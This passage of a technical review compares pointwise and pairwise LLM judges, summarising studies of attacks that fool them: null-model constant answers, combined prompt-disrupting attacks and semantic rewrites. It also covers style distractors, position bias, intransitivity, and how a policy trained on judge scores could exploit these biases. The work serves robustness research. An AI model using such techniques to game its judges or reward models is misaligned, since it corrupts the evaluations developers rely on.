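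Larger judges were not reliably harder to fool. Among Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters had few false acceptances and good accuracy, while those with 32 and 72 billion accepted more empty replies. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts helped the 72-billion model somewhat, but raised the 7-billion model's average false acceptance rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

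Training made the largest difference. An earlier model, fine-tuned on 160,000 ordinary examples of the checking task, accepted 1.1% of the empty replies. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 solutions cut off after their first sentence, all labelled as wrong, which lowered the average acceptance rate to 0.1%. None of the test replies appeared among these added examples.

The team did not show the same replies to a pairwise judge. Comparing them with a real solution would probably expose most of them, and an attack on public benchmarks provides some evidence for this.

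### A constant answer that wins comparisons

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted a "null model" that returns the same text for every question to three benchmarks. The judge, a November 2023 version of GPT-4, compared two answers in AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto and scored single answers in MT-Bench. The researchers could query the judge but could not see the test questions.

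The team first tried constant texts containing self-praise or instructions for the judge to choose them. These won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The team then wrote text that disrupted how the judge read its own prompt, and refined it with an automated search.

| Benchmark | Mode | Constant answer | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Pairwise | 76.9% of comparisons won | 51.3% |
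| Arena-Hard-Auto | Pairwise | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | Pointwise | 9.55 out of 10 | 8.96 out of 10 |

AlpacaEval also publishes a win rate that corrects for answer length. The constant answer scored even higher on that measure, at 86.5%, because it was short.

This result limits the argument that a trick must work against every rival. One fixed text beat real answers to hundreds of questions, though its writers had not seen any of the questions. It won by confusing the judge about what it was comparing rather than by competing on quality, so the content of the rival answer hardly mattered. The argument applies better to the self-praising texts, which left the comparison intact and lost almost every time.

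The experiment doesn't show that the two modes are equally easy to attack. The search ran for six times as many steps for AlpacaEval as for MT-Bench, and the paper doesn't report results for a shorter AlpacaEval search. But even before any search, the disruptive text won 59.5% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, more than the best verified model did.

The search made a large difference with two other pairwise judges. The disruptive text on its own won 1.4% of comparisons judged by Llama 3 8B and 0.2% of those judged by Llama 3 70B. After a search against each judge, it won 86.3% and 91.6%. A developer who had tested only the first version would have concluded that both judges were safe. The pairwise results of Raina and colleagues may also make judges look safer than they are, because their search was much weaker.

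Keeping the judge's exact prompt secret gave little protection. When Zheng and colleagues ran the search on paraphrased prompts and then tested the resulting text on the official one, it still won 80.2% of comparisons with Llama 3 8B as the judge.

### The same attacks in both modes

A broader test comes from Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, who built a framework called RobustJudge. It applies 15 known attacks to LLM judges in both modes, on tasks that include translation, programming and mathematics. The attacker can change their own answer but can't see the competing one. Averaged over all 15 attacks, the success rates on translation were:

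| Judge | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 18% |
| Mistral 7B | 71% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61% | 4% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 60% | 18% |

Li and colleagues give much the same explanation as Raina and colleagues, that a second answer gives the judge a stable point of comparison for the manipulated one. However, the two columns measure different things. A pointwise attack succeeds if the score rises at all, after correcting for any change in the answer's measured quality. A rise from 3 to 4 out of 10 counts, even though a score of 4 would beat few competitors. A pairwise attack succeeds if the judge fails to choose the dataset's reference answer, which is usually much harder for the attacker to achieve.

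The pairwise measure is also flawed in the other direction, because it includes mistakes the judge would have made without any attack. On questions testing professional knowledge, one attack never raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores, yet the same model failed to choose the reference answer in 36% of comparisons, probably because it couldn't identify the correct answer.

Some of the gaps are too large for these definitions to explain. One attack that combines several simpler ones raised Llama 3.3 70B's translation scores by an average of 5.2 points out of 10. When the same model compared the attacked translation with the reference, it chose the reference 97% of the time. It was hardly safer than Llama 3.1 8B in pointwise mode but much safer in pairwise mode, perhaps because a stronger model can make better use of the second answer. This comparison covers only two models and 30 translation problems,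 so it may not generalise.

The advantage of pairwise judging did not hold on every task. Li and colleagues report detailed results for three of the attacks on the four smaller judges across all eight tasks, a total of 96 combinations. The pairwise failure rate was higher than the pointwise one in about a fifth of them, mostly in summarisation, programming and knowledge questions. The combined attack succeeded every time in both modes when Mistral 7B judged generated code. When Qwen2.5-7B judged mathematics, it succeeded 95% of the time in pointwise mode and less than 2% in pairwise mode.

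The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much as whether the judge scores one answer or compares two. The success rate of one attack on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0% to 73% across three widely used prompts. A study that compares a pointwise prompt with a pairwise one may therefore be measuring the effect of the wording as well as the effect of adding a second answer.

Li and colleagues also attacked a commercial judge, Alibaba's PAI-Judge, in pointwise mode. Standard attacks failed, but a combination of two techniques succeeded. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the combination raised the average of the judge's detailed scores from about 1.5 to over 6.

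### Newer judges

Developers can filter out some attacks that insert strange text, because the text is conspicuous. In *Turning Bias into Bugs*, Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026) instead rewrote good answers in ways meant to preserve their meaning, and used the judge's verdicts to learn which changes it rewarded. They tested o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B in both modes, with a limit of 25 attempts per answer. More than 65% of the attacks obtained a better verdict than the original answer. Some permitted changes, such as adding an invented citation, went beyond style, so a judge that checked facts could have penalized them.

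Both modes were vulnerable, but the results don't show which was more so, because the scales differed and the original answers had different amounts of room to improve. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, the average gain was 2.69 points in pointwise mode, on a scale from 1 to 9, and 1.42 in pairwise mode, on a scale from −1 to 1 for one benchmark and −2 to 2 for the other. Rewrites that worked on one judge often failed on another, so an attacker would usually need access to the target judge.

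### What a second answer protects against

The case for pairwise judges is strongest when the attacker tries to make a weak answer look good, because a real answer next to it usually makes the weakness easier to see. However, the pairwise judge that Bukharin and colleagues used missed most of the attacks on one of their reward models. A second answer offers little protection when the inserted text interferes with how the judge reads its prompt, because the judge may no longer be comparing the two answers.

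Almost all of the evidence for an advantage comes from general-purpose language models released before 2025 and prompted to act as judges, not from the scalar reward models that developers commonly use in training. None of these studies attacked a scalar model and a pairwise model trained from the same starting point on the same comparisons. UniEval and the retrained checker of Zhao and colleagues suggest that a judge's training could matter more than the number of answers it reads.

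Which mode is safer against a determined attacker is still an open question for current judges. The rank measure that Raina and colleagues used would suit a new test because it means the same thing in both modes, but the search for attacks would have to be equally thorough in each.

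## Which kind of judge is swayed more by style?

A confident tone, elaborate wording or neat formatting can also be enough to make a judge favor an answer. Researchers call such a feature a distractor when it is irrelevant to what the judge should be assessing. Two studies of distractors found pairwise judges easier to sway than pointwise ones, while Raina and colleagues found the opposite for phrases added to the end of an answer.

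### Rewriting the losing answer

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested four open-weight models as judges, two with 3 billion parameters and two with 70 or 72 billion. Pointwise judges gave scores from 1 to 7. Pairwise judges could declare a tie. They saw each pair in both orders, and the team combined the results.

One experiment used MT-Bench, which has 80 questions with answers from six models. Researchers recorded which answer in each pair the judge preferred. They then had another language model, o3-mini, rewrite the losing answer to add one of three distractors, and asked the judge again. The distractors were assertiveness, prolixity (dense, elaborate wording) and sycophancy (flattery and exaggerated politeness). The researchers told o3-mini to leave the facts unchanged, including any mistakes. In one assertive rewrite, an answer stating that 15 people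 had got on a bus was changed to say that this was "indisputable".

A verdict counted as flipped if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer. About 35% of verdicts flipped in pairwise mode and 9% in pointwise mode, with little difference between the three distractors.

Another experiment used 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program could check, such as a required keyword or number of paragraphs. The team told the judges to assess only whether answers followed these rules. Both answers in a pair followed all of them, but one also had a distractor, so the correct verdict was a tie. Pointwise judges gave the two answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, while pairwise judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7%.

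| Judge | Flips, pointwise | Flips, pairwise | Ties on equal answers, pointwise | Ties on equal answers, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

The team also tested whether a confident tone could make up for a real fault. They compared answers that followed every formatting rule with assertive answers that broke one, two or all three. Without the assertive tone, judges could identify the better answer in both modes, especially when the other answer broke several rules. With the assertive tone, the two larger judges became much less accurate in pairwise mode when the worse answer broke only one or two rules, but their accuracy in pointwise mode hardly changed.

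Tripathi and colleagues then tried to move the three lowest-ranked models up a leaderboard by making their answers more assertive. They ranked models by Elo ratings, which are based on wins and losses, and in pointwise mode they counted the higher of two scores as a win. With Llama 3.3 70B as a pairwise judge, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B all rose considerably. The pointwise ranking changed less, but it was inaccurate from the start because it placed GPT-4, the strongest of the six models, in the bottom three.

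Some verdicts might have flipped even if o3-mini had rewritten the answers without adding a distractor. It is a much stronger model than most of the six whose answers it rewrote, so it may have made some answers clearer as well as more assertive. The paper describes no control that tests this.

Close comparisons are also unstable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models judge each of 29 pairs 50 times, with the answers in random order. On average, about 14% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict for the same pair. Rewording the judge's instructions while keeping their meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Tripathi and colleagues avoided most of the run-to-run variation by reading the judge's token probabilities, but a neutral rewrite could still have changed the verdict on some close pairs.

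### A good answer to a different question

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2025) used pairs in which people had already identified the better answer. LLMBar-Adversarial has 319 such pairs, where one answer follows the instruction and the other looks better but doesn't follow it. In most, the worse answer is a good response to a slightly different instruction. For instance, one prompt asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The better answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner, while the worse one lists many uses of AI in medicine, finance and everyday life.

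The team also tested the judges on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench. In pointwise mode, the answer with the higher score won. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people:

| Judge | Misleading pairs, pointwise | Misleading pairs, pairwise | Ordinary pairs, pointwise | Ordinary pairs, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
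| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

All four judges did better on the misleading pairs when they scored answers separately, and better on the ordinary pairs when they compared them. GPT-4o got only 6 more of the 319 misleading pairs right by scoring, too few to show a real difference.

On the misleading pairs, GPT-3.5's pointwise accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. In pairwise mode, it was wrong nearly two-thirds of the time, so something about the worse answers biased its judgments toward them.

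The results for Llama 3.1 8B are unclear because the paper's tables are inconsistent. One table lists 61.4% for pointwise judging of the misleading pairs and 48.6% for pairwise judging, but another lists 61.4% for pairwise judging. Pointwise judging was therefore ahead by about 13 percentage points or not at all. A chart also appears to show this model doing better with pointwise judging on the ordinary pairs, unlike the other four models.

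Whether pairwise judging did worse than pointwise judging depended on the kind of misleading answer. In 92 pairs, the worse answer responded to a similar instruction that GPT-4 had invented, instead of the real one. GPT-3.5 judged 62% of these pairs correctly in pointwise mode and 34% in pairwise mode. In another 47 pairs, GPT-4 had deliberately written the worse answer to be unhelpful, and GPT-3.5 judged 38% correctly in pointwise mode and 40% in pairwise mode. Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for judging, showed the same pattern.

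Jeong and colleagues asked a pairwise judge to explain the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing, then read 100 explanations that had led to a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the worse answer's faults but gave them too little weight. The judge was apparently GPT-3.5, so stronger models may fail for other reasons.

Jeong and colleagues suggest that comparison draws attention to superficial differences. They cite psychological research on how people simplify complex choices by considering only some of the information. An interviewer choosing between two engineers, for example, might pick the more fluent speaker over the one with better technical skills.

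Human annotators don't always behave this way. Bansal, Dang and Grover found in *Peering Through Preferences* (2024) that annotators rated denser answers higher but preferred accuracy when they compared answers directly. LLM judges' tendency to be more superficial when comparing may therefore come from how they work or were trained, not from comparison itself.

GPT-4o's good results may not extend to other strong judges. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five pairwise judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. The study measured bias as the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one. GPT-4o had a bias of 0.10, compared with 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

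Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it is reasonable. But on a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while the four judges other than GPT-4o preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Soumik did not test the same judges in pointwise mode, so the study doesn't show whether scoring each answer separately would have reduced the bias.

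### How a coarse scale can hide a bias

The main objection to the findings in favour of pointwise judges is that a coarse scale registers few changes of any kind. A judge that gives most answers a 5 will rarely change its score because an answer sounds confident, but it will also miss many real differences in quality.

Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 7 and divides its probability between 5 and 6. It scores answer A slightly higher than answer B until someone rewrites B in a more confident tone.

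| Answer | Probability of 5 | Probability of 6 | Most likely score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 30% | 5 | 5.3 |
| B | 80% | 20% | 5 | 5.2 |
| B, rewritten | 60% | 40% | 5 | 5.4 |

Suppose a pairwise judge and a pointwise judge assign the same probabilities to each answer's possible scores. The pairwise judge picks the answer with the higher average score, so it chooses A at first and B after B is rewritten in a more confident tone. If the pointwise judge reports only the most likely score, it gives both answers a 5 before and after the rewrite. It seems more robust, but the confident tone shifts its probabilities just as much. Its reported scores also don't show that A was better before the rewrite.

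The bias reappears if the judge reports an average score weighted by its token probabilities. B's score then rises from 5.2 to 5.4 and overtakes A's, as in the pairwise comparison. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves more generally that a single most likely score can hide differences that a probability-weighted score preserves.

Rounding also does not remove the bias from a large number of scores. Suppose the average scores are spread evenly between whole numbers and a confident tone adds 0.2 to each. After rounding, four in five scores are unchanged and one in five rises by a whole point, so the mean gain is still 0.2. A test that counts changed scores would make this judge look fairly robust, but a policy trained on thousands of its scores would still earn more reward by sounding confident.

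An attacker can also exploit these preferences. In the attacks by Yang and colleagues, longer text and more italics were associated with better verdicts from all five judges.

Several studies confirm that scoring misses real differences between answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer and by comparing the two directly. Its scores tied in 59.8% of pairs, even on a scale from 0 to 100, while its direct comparisons tied in only 3.9%. Comparison also did better on the study's measure of correct choices, 80.6% to 60.5%, so many of the answers with tied scores were not equal in quality.

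*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) found a similar problem when two language models judged descriptions of a simulated lander. The stronger model gave so many scores of 0 or 9 that half of the pairs tied. When it ranked the descriptions in a group instead, only 2.7% of pairs tied. The stronger model was better than the weaker one at ranking but worse at scoring.

Judges often have more information than their most likely score shows. Wang and colleagues found that when two answers had the same most likely score, comparing their average scores could often still identify the better one. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) likewise attributes the advantage of comparison to where the scores fall on the scale, not to a better ordering of the papers.

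### How much of the difference does the scale explain?

Tripathi and colleagues averaged their pointwise scores over token probabilities, which should have made small biases visible. But they report that 85% to 93% of scores were identical. Averages rarely match exactly unless they are rounded or the judge puts almost all its probability on one score, and they don't explain which happened.

The scale's upper limit may be part of the reason. Every answer in the test for ties followed all the formatting rules and so deserved a 7. If the judge gave the plain answer a 7, the confident one couldn't score higher, whereas a pairwise judge can always prefer one perfect answer to another. The high rate of ties is correct for this task, but it doesn't show that a confident tone would leave a score of 4 unchanged.

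It is also unclear how much rounding contributed to the gap between the 9% and 35% rates of flipped verdicts. Rounding would make tied scores common, and a tied pair doesn't fit the design because it has no losing answer. Tripathi and colleagues don't explain how they treated pairs whose original scores tied.

The answers that broke formatting rules are better evidence of a real difference between the modes. Pointwise judges could still tell which answer was better after the team made the worse one more assertive, so they weren't ignoring every change. But breaking a rule may lower a score by a whole point or more, so this test doesn't show whether pointwise judges would also detect a smaller fault.

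A coarse scale can't explain Jeong and colleagues' results on misleading pairs either. For these pairs, they averaged the scores over token probabilities, and GPT-4o-mini was still 10 points more accurate in pointwise mode than in pairwise mode, and GPT-4 was 5 points more accurate.

On the ordinary MT-Bench pairs, Jeong and colleagues used whole-number scores, which probably made pointwise judging look worse than it was, so they repeated the comparison with averaged scores on 358 chat prompts from RewardBench. Pairwise judging was still more accurate for all four models tested, by 4 to 12 points. GPT-4o scored 93.9% in pairwise mode and 90.2% in pointwise mode. The finding that each mode does better on a different kind of pair doesn't depend on rounding.

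A fairer test would compare the effect of a distractor with the effect of a known difference in quality. In the invented example, the confident tone is worth 0.2 points and A's real advantage over B is 0.1, so the tone has twice the effect of the difference in quality. That ratio would mean the same thing on any scale, but neither study reports it for both modes.

### Assessing each answer alone before comparing

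Jeong and colleagues designed a method called PREPAIR to combine the strengths of both modes. The judge first reads the instruction and one answer and writes a short assessment, then does the same for the other answer without seeing the first. Finally, it reads the instruction, both answers and both assessments, and chooses the better answer, without giving a score at any stage.

To check that the benefit came from assessing the answers separately, the team also tested a version in which the judge wrote an assessment of each answer while it could see both. These are the results on the misleading pairs:

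| Judge | Ordinary pairwise | Assessments with both answers visible | PREPAIR | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.1% | 37.6% | 54.2% | 52.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40.8% | 43.3% | 53.6% | Not reported |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 61.4% | 70.8% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.0% | 68.7% | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 78.4% | 80.9% | 82.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 86.2% | 86.2% | 87.8% |

PREPAIR helped most with weaker judges. For GPT-3.5, nearly all the gain came from hiding the other answer during the assessment. For GPT-4o, PREPAIR made almost no difference. Asking the judge to reason as usual with both answers visible lowered accuracy for four of the six judges and raised it only slightly for the other two.

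The paper's reported average improvement of 24.48% is the mean of each judge's relative gain, so GPT-3.5's rise from 36.1% to 54.2% counts as a gain of 50%. Accuracy rose by an average of about 11 percentage points, or 9 if the higher of the two pairwise figures for Llama 3.1 is correct.

On the ordinary MT-Bench pairs, PREPAIR kept most of the advantage of pairwise judging. It was as accurate as ordinary pairwise comparison or slightly more accurate for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and about 3 points less accurate for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.

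PREPAIR needs three judge calls to compare a single pair, where an ordinary pairwise judge needs one. The proportional increase is smaller when several answers to the same prompt compete, because the judge can reuse its assessment of each answer. When the judge compares every pair in a group of eight, PREPAIR adds 8 calls to the usual 28. Jeong and colleagues tested the method only on fixed pairs, so their results don't show whether it would withstand a policy trained against it.

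Having GPT-3.5 first write its own criteria for a good answer to each instruction also helped. Its pairwise accuracy on the misleading pairs rose from 36.1% to 53.9%, slightly above its pointwise accuracy, and adding PREPAIR raised it to 58.3%. Much of the weakness that Jeong and colleagues found in pairwise judging therefore depends on how the judge approaches the comparison, which developers can change with a prompt.

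### Why did appended phrases have the opposite effect?

The phrases that Raina and colleagues tested worked far better in pointwise mode. That result is compatible with the findings on style because the judges were given different kinds of text.

The phrases were out of place in the answers, and a normal answer alongside may have made them look like a fault. But a confident tone appears in many good answers, so a judge may associate it with quality. Tone is also one of the few differences between two answers with the same content. If a second answer makes all differences more noticeable, it would expose a strange phrase but make a polished style more appealing.

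Which kind of judge is swayed more also depends on the size of the effect. The most successful phrases raised scores by a point or more on a five-point scale, enough to show up even in whole-number scores. A distractor that adds a fifth of a point usually disappears in rounding, but it can decide a comparison between two nearly equal answers. Tripathi and colleagues deliberately included many such pairs. The phrases were tested against both good and bad answers, so a small advantage would have changed fewer verdicts.

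This explanation fits the results but is untested, since none of these three studies gave the same judges both kinds of text in both modes. Raina and colleagues also relied mainly on one small, older model, while the studies of style used newer and mostly larger chat models. Differences between the models, rather than the text, could explain some of the disagreement.

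## What can go wrong only when two answers are read together?

A pairwise judge can favour an answer for appearing first, and the content of one answer can change how the judge reads the other. Neither can happen when a judge reads one answer at a time. A pairwise judge's verdicts can also contradict each other when there are three or more answers to compare.

### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to prefer the answer shown first, or the one shown second, regardless of content. In an influential early measurement, described in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 wrote two answers to each of the 80 opening questions in MT-Bench, and three judges compared each pair in both orders. A judge was consistent if it gave the same result both times.

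| Judge | Consistent | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

The remaining outputs were in the wrong format. The test was hard because the two answers were often about equally good. When the answers were identical, the judges always declared a tie.

Some of Claude v1's bias was towards the name "Assistant A", which the prompt gave to the first answer. After the team renamed the assistants, Claude v1 was consistent in 56.2% of cases and favoured the second answer more often than the first. The team also asked the judges to score each answer instead of choosing between them, with both answers still in one prompt. GPT-3.5 became more consistent, but GPT-4's consistency fell to 51.2%.

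Position bias is still large in some recent models. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, had three judges compare pairs of news summaries in both orders. They set the judges to give their most likely output, to keep random variation to a minimum. The table shows how many pairs received verdicts that depended on the order:

| Judge | Order-dependent pairs | Favoured first | Favoured second | Other changes |
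|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

The main experiments used 1,000 pairs. If this test used the same pairs, the order of the answers affected about nine in ten of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and one in seven of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's.

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, with every pair judged in both orders. Some judges favoured the first answer and others the second, and the strength of the bias varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 was again among the five judges most affected by answer order on conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers.

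The direction of the bias can differ even for the same model. In the table above, GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the second summary, but Yagubyan found that it usually chose the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Developers therefore need to measure the bias with their own task and prompt rather than rely on a figure published for the model.

Pointwise judges also have a position bias, but it concerns the order of the score options. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that language models tend to choose scores at particular positions in the list, some favouring the first and others the last. This can distort the scores, but the judge uses the same list for every answer, so no answer gains from its own position in the prompt.

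### Why close answers suffer most

Cai and colleagues describe position bias by adding one term to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + b) if A appears first

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) − b) if A appears second

Here b is the judge's bias, positive if it favours the first answer and negative if it favours the second. When the gap between the two scores is larger than |b|, the better answer is likely to win in either position. When the gap is smaller, the answer in the favoured position is likely to win, even if it is the worse one.

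Zhang and colleagues fitted a similar model that also allows for ties. Their estimates imply that if Claude Haiku 4.5 compared two equally good summaries and didn't call a tie, it would choose the second about 99% of the time. The figure is 76% for GPT-4o-mini and 55% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The MT-Bench results show the same dependence on the gap in quality. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and Claude v1, two models of similar ability, it was consistent in 67.5% of cases. When it compared answers from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it was consistent in 98.8%. GPT-4 was also more consistent on mathematics and coding questions (86%) than on humanities questions (36%), where the better answer is often less clear. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey by Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), also describes position bias as strongest when the gap in quality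 is small.

This matters for training because a policy's answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. The test with two GPT-3.5 answers closely resembles a comparison within a GRPO group, where one policy writes every answer. If training makes those answers more alike, their order will decide more of the comparisons. A judge that looks reliable on a benchmark of clearly different answers can therefore become less reliable during training, even though the judge hasn't changed.

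GRPO can also amplify the resulting noise. Suppose a group has eight equally good answers, and each comparison is a coin toss because the order is random. The answers' win rates will typically differ from one half by about 0.19. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so these chance differences produce advantages as large as those from real differences in quality.

### Judging both orders

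The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and combine the results. Suppose a judge has a bias of b = 1.5 towards the first answer. The table shows A's chance of winning for four leads over B. In the last column, the judge names the more likely winner in each order, and a disagreement counts as a tie.

| A's lead in score | No bias | A first | A second | Average of both orders | Combined verdict |
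|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 82% | 18% | 50% | Tie |
| 0.2 | 55% | 85% | 21% | 53% | Tie |
| 1 | 73% | 92% | 38% | 65% | Tie |
| 3 | 95% | 99% | 82% | 90% | A wins |

For equal answers, the bias cancels and the average is exactly 50%. For unequal answers, the average still favours the better one, but less strongly than an unbiased judge would. Some distortion remains because the bias in this model adds a fixed amount inside σ. It would cancel exactly in every row if it added a fixed number of percentage points to the first answer's chance. Cai and colleagues point out that a Bradley-Terry model with one score per answer generally can't reproduce these distorted averages.

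Counting disagreements as ties loses more information. Zheng and colleagues used this rule, which they call conservative, in their main experiments. In the example, the rule produces a tie even when an unbiased judge would prefer A 73% of the time.

Wang and colleagues measured how much the choice of rule can matter by asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason and then choose between two answers or declare a tie. Accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when they took the most likely verdict in each order and then combined the two, and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities from both orders before taking the most likely verdict. The two methods can differ only when the orders disagree, so even contradictory verdicts contained useful information about which answer was better. They also found that asking judges to reason first made severe position bias more common.

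A developer can remove a constant bias completely by working with log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. For a lead of 1 in the example, A's log-odds are 2.5 when it appears first and −0.5 when it appears second. Half their sum is A's true lead, 1, and half their difference is the bias, 1.5. Zhang and colleagues prove that using both orders separates preference from bias, while a single order gives only the sum of the two. The method works for an individual pair only if the judge reports probabilities. Otherwise a developer has to estimate the bias from many pairs.

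Judging both orders doubles the number of calls, so Zheng and colleagues suggest assigning positions at random when there are many comparisons. In the example, with a lead of 1, A would then win 65% of the time on average, the same as the average of both orders. But any single verdict would depend heavily on A's position.

Changing the judge is another option. Zheng and colleagues added three examples of good judgments to the prompt, which raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% but made each call four times as expensive. The same examples shifted GPT-3.5's bias from the first answer to the second. Pan and colleagues describe training methods that reward a judge for giving the same verdict in both orders. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since a judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

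### Can a policy exploit the order?

A policy normally writes its answer without knowing whether the judge will see it first or second. If positions are random, a constant bias toward one position gives no wording an advantage on average, so training can't teach the policy to exploit it. The bias acts as noise, so each verdict contains less information about quality and the policy needs more comparisons to learn the same thing.

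Turning disagreements into ties has a different drawback. In the example, A could lose its entire 1-point lead over B and the result would still be a tie. Training would therefore not reward the policy for correcting small faults, although it would not reward adding them either.

Position bias is easier to exploit when the order is predictable. If a benchmark always showed a developer's model first to the judge in the example, the model would beat an equally good opponent 82% of the time. In training, a fixed position gives every answer to a prompt the same boost, which doesn't change their ranking but makes good answers harder to tell apart. Answers that lead the reference by 1 and 2 points would win 92% and 97% of the time, compared with 73% and 88% without the bias.

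Cai and colleagues tested how rankings of models change when one model in each pair is almost always shown first. Using five order-sensitive judges, they kept every comparison with that model first but only 5% of the swapped versions. A ranking method that ignored the order became much worse at predicting people's preferences, while their own method, which estimates each judge's bias, remained stable. This imbalance also occurs in practice, as PandaLM, one of their three datasets, originally showed its answers in a one-sided order.

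Even when the order of the two answers is random, a policy could exploit a position bias that depends on the text. Suppose a certain opening sentence raises an answer's chance of winning by 20 percentage points when the answer comes first and lowers it by 5 when it comes second. The average gain is 7.5 points, so the policy would learn to use that sentence. Judging each pair in both orders would leave the same average gain.

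There is little evidence on how common such wording is. Zhang and colleagues estimate a single bias for each judge, as do Cai and colleagues, so neither study can detect it. Raina and colleagues gained only a little by tailoring their appended phrases to one fixed position.

### Verdicts that go in circles

Position bias can also make a judge's verdicts contradict each other. Suppose three answers are equally good and the judge favours whichever appears first. If A appears before B, B before C, and C before A, the judge is likely to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This kind of cycle is called intransitivity.

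Cai and colleagues show that such loops can help measure the bias. If you add the three log-odds around the loop, the differences in score cancel and the total is 3b. A developer could therefore estimate the bias without showing the same pair in both orders. But the calculation assumes that each answer has a single underlying score. A judge with no position bias could produce the same total if its preferences were circular.

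Real cycles can arise when a judge weighs several qualities. Suppose it ranks three answers as follows and prefers whichever answer is better on more of the three qualities:

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Completeness | C | A | B |

Suppose answer A beats answer B on accuracy and completeness, B beats answer C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and completeness. A pairwise judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A makes a reasonable choice each time, but its three verdicts don't form a ranking. A pointwise judge that gave 3, 2 or 1 points for each quality would give all three answers the same total.

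Tripathi and colleagues measured intransitivity, where a judge prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C, on UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with several answers each. It occurred in 10.8% of samples with Llama 3 8B and 7.6% with Llama 3 70B. When they asked about instruction following, the rates were 8.5% and 6.0%. A judge that picked every winner by tossing a coin would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

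Noise could explain much of this. If a judge had a perfectly consistent ranking of three answers but gave the wrong verdict 14% of the time, independently for each pair, it would still produce a cycle in about 12% of cases. The 14% figure is about how often verdicts varied in Yagubyan's repeated trials with other judges. Tripathi and colleagues varied the order of the answers to reduce the effect of position bias, but their results don't separate stable cycles from accidental ones. That would require repeating each comparison many times.

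Stronger judges and better prompts have not eliminated intransitivity. *ELSPR* (2025) calls the intransitivity of models like GPT-4 significant. It also notes that the six prompt templates Xu, Ruis and colleagues tried in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) brought limited improvement.

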